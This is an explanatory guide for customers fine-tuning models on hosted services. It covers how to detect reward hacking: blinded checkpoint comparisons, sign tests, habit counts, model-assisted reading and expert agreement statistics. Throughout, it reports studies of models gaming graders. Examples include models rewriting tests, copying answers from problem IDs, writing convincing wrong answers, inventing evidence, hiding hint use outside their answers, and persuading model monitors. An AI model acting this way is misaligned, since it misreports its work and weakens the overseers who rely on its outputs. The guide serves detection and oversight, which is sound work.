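Even a slight tendency to cheat can grow. In *Checking the Checkers*, six models first learned from another model's outputs, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all, so the risk varies between models.

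An alternative to restarting is to penalize the exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a fixed penalty for detected hacking on a model that had already learned to hack. Hacking fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Removing the hacked examples before training worked better, keeping hacking near zero throughout. A penalty is reasonable if the exploit is easy to detect, as an invented clause is, and restarting would waste a lot of useful training. It is much riskier if the detector misses some versions of the exploit.

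Reading sampled outputs has to continue after the restart. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small models with access to their own test code tried from the first step to rewrite the tests, but failed. They largely stopped trying, and later succeeded by replacing the tests with simple print statements. A few clean readings soon after a repair could therefore come from a similar lull.

A repaired reward can also fail later in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards on simulated tasks such as traffic control, and new models trained on them mostly did well. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A customer who extends a run after fixing the grader should keep reading outputs from the extra steps.

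## Comparing checkpoints side by side

Some exploits look harmless in any single output and become a problem only when they spread, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training to see whether the habit was spreading. A customer can do something similar by giving several checkpoints the same prompts and comparing the answers.

In the security questionnaire, for example, an explanation might end with the assurance to the client that Copernicus works "in line with industry best practice". A reader who checked only this sentence would probably accept it, because the policy calls the company's measures industry-standard. But suppose the phrase ends 2% of explanations before training and 68% by step 16. By then it also appears in answers to questions that the policy doesn't cover, where it has no basis.

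### Setting up the comparison

A good comparison includes the untrained model and an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, where the service has kept them. The untrained model shows which habits existed before training. The early checkpoint helps separate ordinary effects of training, such as learning the output format, from anything that develops later. The middle checkpoint shows whether a habit grows with the reward or comes and goes.

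All four versions should answer the same prompts. OpenAI warns that the mean training reward is not directly comparable from step to step because each step uses different prompts, and training outputs are not directly comparable for the same reason. If step 4 included easy questions about encryption and step 16 included questions about gaps in the policy, the answers would differ even if the model hadn't changed. Validation outputs avoid this problem, but a separate set of test prompts is better still because the service may have used the validation reward to decide which checkpoints to keep.

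The settings also have to match, including the system prompt, temperature, length limit, tools and amount of reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much the amount of reasoning can matter. Kaplan used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, without a grader, to train small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked them unrelated questions, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed.

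One model was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, it scored about 1 percentage point worse than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the margin of error. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points worse. A customer who sampled one checkpoint with reasoning and another without could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training. If users will be able to turn reasoning down, it is worth comparing the checkpoints both ways.

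Kaplan also found that scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so generating all the outputs in one session is safest.

Four samples per prompt from each version is a reasonable number. With 40 prompts and four versions, that makes 640 outputs, but software can do most of the counting, and people need to read only some of them. A reader compares two versions at a time, as follows:

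1. For each prompt, a script picks two samples from each checkpoint and labels the pairs "set A" and "set B". It decides at random which checkpoint is A, and makes a new choice for every prompt.
2. The script removes step numbers, rewards and file names, shuffles the prompts and stores the key where the reader can't see it.
3. The reader checks all four outputs against the policy, then records which set is better, or a tie, with a short reason.
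4. Someone opens the key only after the reader has recorded every verdict.

Comparing two checkpoints on 40 prompts this way means reading 160 outputs, which would take one and a half to four hours at the pace given earlier. Adding a few dummy prompts where both sets come from the same checkpoint is a useful check. If the reader nearly always prefers set A on these, the order is influencing the verdicts.

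### How an unchanged model can seem to change

A language model usually answers the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a checkpoint cites an invented clause in 10% of its outputs, and the customer draws two batches of 40 from it. Each batch should contain about four invented clauses, but the two counts will differ by four or more about one time in five. A customer who found two in the first batch and six in the second might conclude that the exploit had tripled, although both batches came from the same checkpoint.

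Kaplan measured this effect by sampling 40 model configurations twice each. On one set of questions, the two scores for the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. Most of the noise came from the models' answers rather than from the language model that scored them. When that language model rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Human readers may be less consistent, so it makes sense to repeat a few prompts to check.

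Comparing answers prompt by prompt removes some of the noise. If A and B are the scores of two checkpoints on the same prompt, the variance of the difference between them is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two checkpoints' scores rise and fall together across prompts, as they usually do for checkpoints from one run. Subtracting it makes the paired comparison less noisy than a comparison of two overall averages, which is why Miller recommends pairing.

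Pairing leaves the randomness in each answer, which only more samples can reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much each method helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, a gap between overall averages must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many samples alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

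Several samples per prompt are useful for comparing checkpoints, although one output from each of many prompts is better for finding an exploit. Across many tests, Wang found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. His data come from questions with right and wrong answers, so this may not hold for written explanations.

If a service provides only one output per prompt at each validation step, averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints can partly make up for the missing samples. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, the difference was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per task, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the ratio rose to 3.5. However, averaging can hide when an exploit starts to spread.

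Even a careful comparison can miss a modest change. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points when a model nearly always gave the desired answer, but only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. With 35 single questions about harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, and halving it would take four times as many questions. A customer with 40 prompts should therefore expect to detect only large changes.

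### Forty prompts and a sign test

Suppose the mean reward on the 40 questionnaire prompts rises from 0.68 at step 4 to 0.81 at step 16. Readers who don't know which checkpoint is which prefer the earlier one on 21 prompts, prefer the later one on 9, and call the other 10 ties.

The sign test shows how surprising this split would be if the readers had no real preference. It leaves out the ties, so 30 prompts remain. Under the assumption of no preference, each of these is like a coin toss, and the chance of 21 or more heads in 30 tosses is 2.1%. A split of 21 to 9 in favour of the later checkpoint would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the figure:

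p = 2 × [C(30, 21) + C(30, 22) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.043

C(30, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 30 tosses. The resulting probability is below the conventional 0.05 threshold, so chance alone doesn't explain the readers' preference very well. The reward went up while blinded readers tended to prefer the earlier checkpoint's outputs, which is a good reason to delay deployment and look for the cause.

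The test doesn't show that the model is reward hacking, because the later checkpoint might instead be overfitted, or its answers might be accurate but unpleasant to read. The 0.043 is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the readers had no preference between the two checkpoints, not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good.

The test also doesn't measure how much worse the later checkpoint is. The earlier one won 70% of the 30 decided prompts (Wilson interval 52% to 83%), but only 21 of the full 40. The readers' reasons would show whether they noticed invented policy or just disliked a few adjectives.

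The result is also fragile, because if one of the 21 verdicts had gone the other way, the split would have been 20 to 10 and p would have been about 0.10. A customer who tested all six pairs of the four versions would also be more likely to get a low p by luck, so it is better to choose the main pair in advance.

A high p-value also doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Even if readers truly preferred the earlier checkpoint on 70% of decided prompts, a test on 30 such prompts would give a p-value below 0.05 only 59% of the time.

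Each prompt should count only once in the test, however many samples the readers saw, because outputs from the same prompt are not independent.

### Counting a habit at each checkpoint

The readers' reasons for preferring one checkpoint often suggest a habit in the outputs that is worth counting. If the closing assurance about best practice comes up in several of the reasons, the customer should first define it, for example as a final sentence that claims the company meets some general standard without naming one from the policy. A program can find likely phrases, but someone should check the matches and read some of the other outputs for wordings the program missed.

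The counts might look like this, with 160 outputs at each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Mean reward | Outputs with the closing assurance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.61 | 3 | 2% |
| Step 4 | 0.68 | 8 | 5% |
| Step 10 | 0.75 | 45 | 28% |
| Step 16 | 0.81 | 109 | 68% |

The sign test also works for these counts. Suppose the number of samples with the phrase rises on five prompts and falls on two between the untrained model and step 4. The p-value is 0.45, so the early increase could easily be chance. If the number then rises on 17 prompts and falls on two between step 4 and step 10, the p-value is below 0.001, and the habit has clearly spread between those checkpoints.

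The next step is to read the outputs where the habit first appears. At step 4, only eight answers contain the phrase, and most of them can be compared with other samples on the same prompt that end differently. By step 16, most answers contain it, so few are left for comparison. If most of the eight answer questions that the policy doesn't cover, and receive higher rewards than samples that simply admit this, the grader probably treats the assurance as useful content. Grading a few answers with and without the phrase would test this explanation.

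If the customer has logged the training rollouts, they can search those between steps 4 and 10 for the phrase to find more precisely when it spread and which prompts it started on.

The customer should then repeat the count on new prompts, because a habit chosen because it stood out in one set of outputs will often be less common in the next. Kaplan chose to study the two types of behaviour that changed most clearly in a preliminary run, so he wrote new questions for the main experiment. One of the scores fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 points with the new questions.

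A plausible description of what changed can also be useless. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used another company's training service to train a model over 25 steps to play the board game Diplomacy. They produced descriptions of how its behaviour had changed. They then showed language models one excerpt from the first five steps and one from the last five, and asked them which came later, with and without a description.

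A language model wrote 14 descriptions from summaries of the games. Human experts rated them highly, but only 3 made the guesses significantly more accurate. The best descriptions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features. When the researchers grouped related features, 26 of 29 descriptions helped. One described the model taking on the persona of Napoleon and using royal titles. However, the researchers had chosen one excerpt in each pair because it displayed the behaviour, which made the task easier.

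A customer can run a simpler version of this test. A colleague who hasn't seen the outputs gets 20 pairs, each with one early and one late answer, and guesses which answer in each pair came later. The colleague then repeats this with 20 new pairs and a description of the suspected habit. If they do no better, the description is probably too vague, or the habit too rare, to explain what changed.

### When blind preference misleads

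Hiding the labels keeps readers from favouring a checkpoint because they know it is newer or scored higher, but they can still favour an answer because it sounds better. If training teaches the model to write more persuasively without being more accurate, readers may prefer the later checkpoint because of this exploit. For example, they could often choose an answer citing the invented clause 4.2 over an honest but vague explanation.

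Readers should record whether each answer is correct before they choose between the sets. If they prefer the later checkpoint on most prompts but find more errors in its answers, the customer should give the errors more weight than the preference.

Preference can also mislead in the other direction. Readers may dislike a later checkpoint because its explanations are shorter, even though shorter explanations are less likely to claim something the policy doesn't support. Asking separately about accuracy, completeness and style shows which of these explains the preference. It also reveals changes that cancel out in an overall verdict. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven types of behaviour stayed the same, although two of them had clearly changed.

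Hiding the labels may also stop working partway through. A reader who notices that one set usually ends with an assurance about best practice can guess which checkpoint wrote it, and may start to judge the checkpoint instead of the answers. At the end, the customer can ask the reader to guess which sets came from the later checkpoint. If the guesses are mostly right, a second reader could judge copies with the assurance removed, which would also show whether the assurance was the only problem.

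### Evidence that contrast helps detection

The best direct evidence that seeing several outputs together helps expose reward hacking comes from tests of language models, not people. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 records of a coding assistant at work. The assistant behaved honestly in 249 of them and used one or more of 54 kinds of exploit in the other 268. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote the records on request, and three software engineers checked them.

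The researchers then asked six leading models of January 2026 to find the reward hacking. They gave each model either a single record or a cluster of 5 or 10 records. In each cluster, 25%, 50% or 90% of the records were honest. They repeated each test three times with different clusters.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on clusters. These scores are macro F1, which averages the detector's performance on hacked and honest records. Both missed exploits and false alarms lower the score, so 63% is not the share of exploits that GPT-5.2 found. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparison, scoring 34 points higher when it saw 10 records together. On single records it raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits.

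The models also became better at naming the kind of exploit. Most of that improvement came from increasing the number of records from one to five, and going from five to ten added little. The models did better when more of the cluster was honest, which suggests that including plenty of normal work helps detection.

Some of the gain may come from the instructions, because the published prompt tells the detector to compare records and identify outliers, which makes little sense for a single record. The scores on single records were also low partly because the researchers had asked for subtle exploits, which made the test hard. *EvilGenie* reports that, on a different set of coding tasks, a language model was highly effective at spotting reward hacking in unambiguous cases.

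Comparison helped more with some kinds of exploit than with others. Averaged over all cluster sizes, the models were fairly good at identifying mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, but poor at identifying exploits that depend on the purpose of the task, such as padding code with comments to make it look better. Even when they could see other examples, they often dismissed bad code as ordinary poor engineering. They also tended to conclude that the assistant had done nothing wrong when the user in the record had accepted its work.

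Deshpande and colleagues used shuffled clusters of separate records. They didn't test answers to the same prompts from different stages of training, and matching the prompts might make differences easier or harder to see. But a customer who uses a language model to help read the outputs could reasonably show it about five answers to the same prompt at once, most of them from the untrained model. The customer should leave out the rewards and any user approval, and have a person check whatever the model flags.

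## Exploits that a careful reader can miss

A careful reader can miss an exploit for four reasons, and reading more outputs helps reliably with only one of them. The table gives an example of each from the security questionnaire.

| Why the reader misses it | Example | Would a larger sample help? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong but convincing | The explanation calls the company's audits annual, and the policy doesn't | Only if readers catch some of the cases | Running the code, checking each claim, or scoring held-out tasks with known answers |
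| The answer is right, but the model took a shortcut | The model copies the label from a code in the question's reference number | No | Altering the prompt to remove the shortcut |
| The pattern shows only across many outputs | The model answers "yes" to every question | Yes, if someone compares or counts the outputs | Simple tallies |
| The evidence is in reasoning or tool use that the reader can't see | The model's hidden reasoning is a guess at what the policy contains | No | Fuller logs, or altered prompts where the provider hides the reasoning |

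### Wrong answers that convince the reader

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on misled readers, though the models it used are now old. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward approximates people's judgements, on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

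For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, the benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. The researchers chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

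People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and people earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | After training |
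|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which led reviewers to rely more on their tests. On the reading task, it got better at inventing evidence, and one reader accepted an answer because of its made-up statistics.

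In the programming task, the chance that a reviewer would catch a wrong program fell from about 70% to 52%. At those rates, a reader who wanted a 95% chance of catching a fault found in 5% of outputs would need to read 114 outputs instead of 84. A larger sample can make up for such a decline, but it can't reveal a fault that every reader accepts.

### How far to trust the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, casts doubt on the size of the effect. They found in the code that training had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct.

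Fluri and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with the full story available to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the study with human readers.

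The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training setup truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies have to cut long inputs and that people with limited time can't check a long passage either.

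A hosted customer could easily recreate these conditions by accident. For example, the questionnaire's sample training rows leave out the policy, but the model can still learn what a plausible explanation sounds like. Before training, the customer should check that every prompt contains the information needed to answer it, and that no length limit cuts that information off.

The programming experiment also shows why a reader's check should differ from the grader's. The grader ran two simple tests, the reviewers wrote a few more, also simple, and the trained model's wrong programs passed both sets. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. A customer who trains on code should therefore run sampled outputs against more tests than the grader uses, including edge cases that a hurried reviewer would miss.

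A reader can't run a written answer but can check each factual claim against the source, which takes time. Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes, and those readers still accepted many wrong answers. The pace suggested earlier, 36 to 90 seconds per output, allows even less time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the same questions.

A customer can borrow that approach by setting aside about 60 questions and taking the time to agree on the answers before training. They then score each checkpoint against those answers, without using the training grader. If the reward climbs while this score stays flat, the customer has reason to doubt the readers' approval of the newer outputs.

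### Right answers reached by a shortcut

A reader who checks only the final answer can miss an exploit that produces correct answers. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes small Qwen models trained on maths problems in which the problem's ID number was secretly the answer. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged under certain rules. The model reasoned through the rules, wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, and answered 48. That is the correct answer, but the product is actually 96. A reader who followed the argument and checked the final number would probably miss the error unless they also did the multiplication.

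The researchers had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the reasoning and look for cheating. Its F1 score, out of 1, levelled off at about 0.7. It relied mostly on spotting logical errors like the one above. On programming problems, where the prompt contained a solution, a 32B version scored below 0.1. The trained model had learned to follow the solution with a sensible account of why it worked, which looked the same as honest reasoning.

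The wrong-hint test described earlier can expose the shortcut by making it lead to a wrong answer. Suppose each questionnaire prompt carries a reference such as SEC-Y-014, where the "Y" is an analyst's record that the company complies. A model could learn to copy the letter, and its labels would look fine. To check, the customer can swap Y and N on 40 prompts and run them again. If the model got 36 labels right before the swap and only 9 after it, it was relying on the letter. Swapping the letter is a stricter test than deleting it, because a model that relies on the letter will give a wrong answer after a swap but could still guess correctly after a deletion.

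Other things worth altering are file names, dates, the order of the options, and any text that appears in the training rows but not in real use.

This test works only for shortcuts that the customer suspects. To find others, the researchers measured how early in its reasoning the model could earn the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, forced the model to answer each time, and recorded its average reward. A model that has copied the answer can give it almost at once, without most of the reasoning it would need to solve the problem. The researchers treated a model as suspect if its average was higher than the untrained model's.

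With this method, F1 came close to 1.0 in maths and stayed at about 0.6 in programming. The researchers also sorted the outputs into two groups by this measure and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model correctly identified the ID numbers as the difference.

The method requires reasoning that the customer can see, cut and restart, which is possible with an open model but not with o4-mini. It also works less well when the model can guess the answer without much reasoning, as with the questionnaire's three-way label. Swapping the codes would be the better test for that label.

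### Habits that only a count will show

While rerunning the reading experiment, Fluri and colleagues noticed that their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the checkpoint they published from before reinforcement learning chose B in 88.5% of cases. A single answer of B with a page of argument looks normal.

Tallying the letters can expose this preference in very few outputs. If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, an accurate model has about a 0.2% chance of giving the same letter ten times in a row, while a model with a 98% preference for one letter has about an 82% chance. The original study had people judge 250 questions, which was more than enough to reveal the preference, but their task was to decide whether each answer was right, not to count letters.

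In the Diplomacy training run described earlier, the model received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent to another player during certain phases. Yan and colleagues found that it learned to send duplicate messages and also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. They confirmed both behaviours with a simple text search.

A single duplicate looks like an accident, especially if it earns no reward. Once a customer has found an exploit, it is therefore worth searching for similar behaviour in parts of the output that the grader ignores. In any run, it helps to count how often each label, opening sentence and closing sentence appears, and how often text repeats exactly within one rollout.

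### Evidence in hidden reasoning and tool use

A model's reasoning can reveal a shortcut that its answer hides, but it doesn't always. According to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models can exploit subtle cues in a prompt while their reasoning still looks plausible.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a more recent measurement. The study gave misleading hints to 12 open models and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

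| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. This is a good reason for a customer to choose a service that shows the reasoning. The shares varied a lot between models and kinds of hint, though, and for some combinations more than 90% of acknowledgements appeared only in the reasoning.

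These figures may be too optimistic for a model that has trained on a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the monitor could catch a model that used a hint requiring calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because the model had to write out the working. It failed to catch models that used the plain number. The simplest shortcuts leave the least evidence in the reasoning, and models also learn them fastest.

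When the provider hides the reasoning, sampling more answers won't reveal it, so the customer has to test behaviour by altering prompts as described above.

A model with tools might also read a file containing the answers, then submit clean code and a sensible summary. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests coding agents on machine-learning tasks that contain planted, optional shortcuts. To decide whether an agent had cheated, the researchers gave two language models a record of the files it had read and written, its calls to the scoring program, and scores they had recomputed themselves, in addition to its final work. The two models judged that the agents had cheated in 21% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent.

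A customer whose model uses tools should log the same things during training, because a service may delete the working environment when a rollout ends. They can also rerun the submitted code in a fresh environment without the leftover files. If the code fails or scores much lower there, the model was relying on something in the old environment.

### Language models that read every rollout

A language model can read 10,000 rollouts, which is too many for a person. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for this kind of reading. According to Transluce's documentation, users can ask Docent's agent what goes wrong in a set of runs, group similar results, and label individual runs by hand. They can also turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a language model applies to every run.

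Measured error rates show why those hand labels matter. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test in which models reread their own work and flagged clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed such a fault, but it also flagged 40 others, so a person would have had to check 53 answers to find the 13 real cases. Qwen 72B wrongly flagged only 10 answers but caught just 3 of 10 real cases.

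Using several models as readers doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In the coding benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, even the best detector made many mistakes, yet the three best models agreed 90.9% of the time. A single model's verdicts could also change between runs. Across three runs, verdicts were fully consistent on some kinds of exploit, such as code written to suit particular tests, but only 57.1% consistent on tampering with the running program.

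Model readers, like people, can also be persuaded by a good explanation. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes language-model monitors as "surprisingly easy to persuade". Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors tended to clear an assistant because it was open about its inefficient code or excessive tool use. One precaution is to have the model read each rollout twice, with and without the assistant's commentary, and to check the cases where the verdicts differ. Removing the commentary entirely would be a mistake, because the assistant sometimes mentions its exploit there.

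### What people still have to check

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags over a whole run. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit, and the model reader catches 60% of those. Suppose it also flags 3.5% of the clean rollouts, the share of honest records that all the models in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark misjudged. It would then raise about 407 flags, only 60 of them real. At the pace given earlier, a person would need between four and ten hours to check them all. That is far less time than reading every rollout would take, but 40 exploits would still go unflagged.

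The share of flagged rollouts is also a poor estimate of prevalence. If f is the share flagged, a is the false-alarm rate and c is the share of real exploits that the model catches, then:

f = c × prevalence + a × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging gives:

prevalence = (f − a) / (c − a)

In the example, f is 4.07%, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the customer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 3%, the formula would give 1.9%, and at 4% it would give about 0.1%. For rare exploits, the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on how precisely the customer knows the false-alarm rate, so it is usually better to have a person check separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged rollouts.

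False alarms can be much rarer than this when the instructions are detailed. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, language models followed detailed instructions to review 8,600 real coding transcripts. They flagged the coding agent for severely overselling its success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of transcripts from a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Even if every flag was wrong, false alarms affected at most about 0.1% of Transluce's own transcripts. The false alarm rate could be higher on the public transcripts, because the users and tasks were different.

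People also have to check the model's account of what changed during training. A language model wrote 14 descriptions for Yan and colleagues from heavily shortened records, and most of them failed the guessing test described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and then summarised each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked only from those summaries.

The researchers repeated the guessing test with 32 volunteers and 18 descriptions, some from the summaries and some from the sparse autoencoder. The best description, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, made people 52 percentage points more accurate at telling early play from late play. Another, about switching into foreign languages, made them 28 points less accurate, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Only one of the descriptions from the summaries helped.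 A customer who receives a confident summary of a run should ask for the rollouts behind each claim and search the log to check whether the behaviour became more common.

Model-assisted reading did give an early warning in the same project. One training run improved and another stalled. Their rewards looked alike until about step 9, but the autoencoder's features began to differ between the two runs at step 6. Someone had to look at the examples to learn why, and found that the successful model was using the tool that ended a phase of the game, while the other wasn't.

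Before relying on a model to read outputs, the customer needs to test it on outputs that people have already judged. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had begun using language models to monitor its tests but had no reliable labels to check them against. Its staff therefore built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) from manually reviewed transcripts, some with reward hacking and similar behaviour and others confirmed as clean.

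A hosted customer can do this on a small scale with about 100 outputs that its readers have judged carefully, including examples of every known exploit. The customer can use half of them to improve the model reader's instructions and the other half to measure how many exploits the model reader catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The customer should add newly judged outputs from later checkpoints, because a model reader that worked well at step 4 may miss exploits the model has learned by step 16.

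## Reading when domain experts are scarce

To test a model reader, a customer needs outputs that people have already judged, but few people are qualified to judge medical or legal outputs. This shortage is common because reinforcement fine-tuning suits specialist work. OpenAI lists medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law among the best uses, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds tax analysis and assigning ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses.

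OpenAI also says qualified experts should reach the same answers when they work independently with only the information the model gets. If they don't, the customer may need to revise the task. So the customer needs at least two experts before training starts, and will need more of their time later to judge outputs.

### Measuring whether experts agree

The simplest test is to have two experts judge the same outputs separately and count how often they agree. But two readers who pass nearly everything will agree on most outputs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

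kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 outputs:

| | Second doctor flags | Second doctor passes |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor flags | 8 | 6 |
| First doctor passes | 6 | 80 |

They agree on 88 outputs. Each flags 14%, so by chance they would both flag 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0% and both pass 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0%. Chance agreement is therefore about 75.9%:

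kappa = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50

Although the two doctors agree 88% of the time, the second rejects six of the first's 14 flags. A customer who hired only one of them would not know that so many of the flags were open to dispute.

Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are. If each doctor had flagged half the outputs, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. If each had flagged two outputs, with none in common, they would have agreed on 96% and kappa would have been slightly below zero. *LP-Eval* (2026), a test of legal writing by language models, calls this the prevalence paradox and uses a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which stays high when readers agree that nearly everything is fine. AC1 for the two doctors is 0.84, but that is little reassurance when looking for exploits, because the flagged outputs are the ones that matter. It is best to report all four counts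 along with any summary measure.

### How often experts agree in practice

In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, physicians judged whether a model's response met a given criterion, and most responses had two judges. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of responses overall, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. By a rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4, lower than for the two doctors above.

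Differences in physicians' overall strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh physicians don't explain the split. Missing information matters more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when it involved no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the missing facts to a prompt is therefore a sensible first fix, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They also found that surface features such as length barely predict which responses will divide physicians, so a script can't easily pick out the ones that need a second opinion.

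Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to rate. In *MATRI* (2026), experts rating a maternal-health assistant reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on communication quality. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, expert agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on how far it endorsed them.

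Lawyers do no better, and researchers interpret similar agreement scores differently. In two studies, three legally trained people judged each item, and agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two readers. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports 0.615 and calls it reasonably good, while *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports 0.651 and considers it too low for strong conclusions. The more cautious interpretation is safer when a customer is deciding whether to deploy a model. The first study also notes that at least two of the three readers chose the same label for 96% of queries, but with a yes-or-no label, at least two of three readers would always match.

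Disagreement between experts can easily hide a difference between two checkpoints. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study, two experts' ratings of the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points, while the two versions of the system they were comparing differed by only 0.39. If one doctor reads the early checkpoint and another reads the late one, the difference in ratings may come from the doctors rather than the checkpoints, so the same doctor should read both.

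### What a non-expert can check

Many checks require care and access to the sources, but no professional training. In the table, each check that a generalist can make sits beside a related question for an expert:

| A generalist can check whether | An expert has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| The cited guideline exists and contains the quoted sentence | The guideline applies to this patient |
| The dose matches the one in the source | The dose is safe with the patient's other conditions |
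| The cited case exists and the quotation is accurate | The case is still good law and supports the argument |
| The answer gives one diagnosis, as instructed | The diagnosis fits the history |
| The model opened the patient's record before answering | It overlooked something important in the record |
| The same warning ends every answer | The warning belongs in this one |

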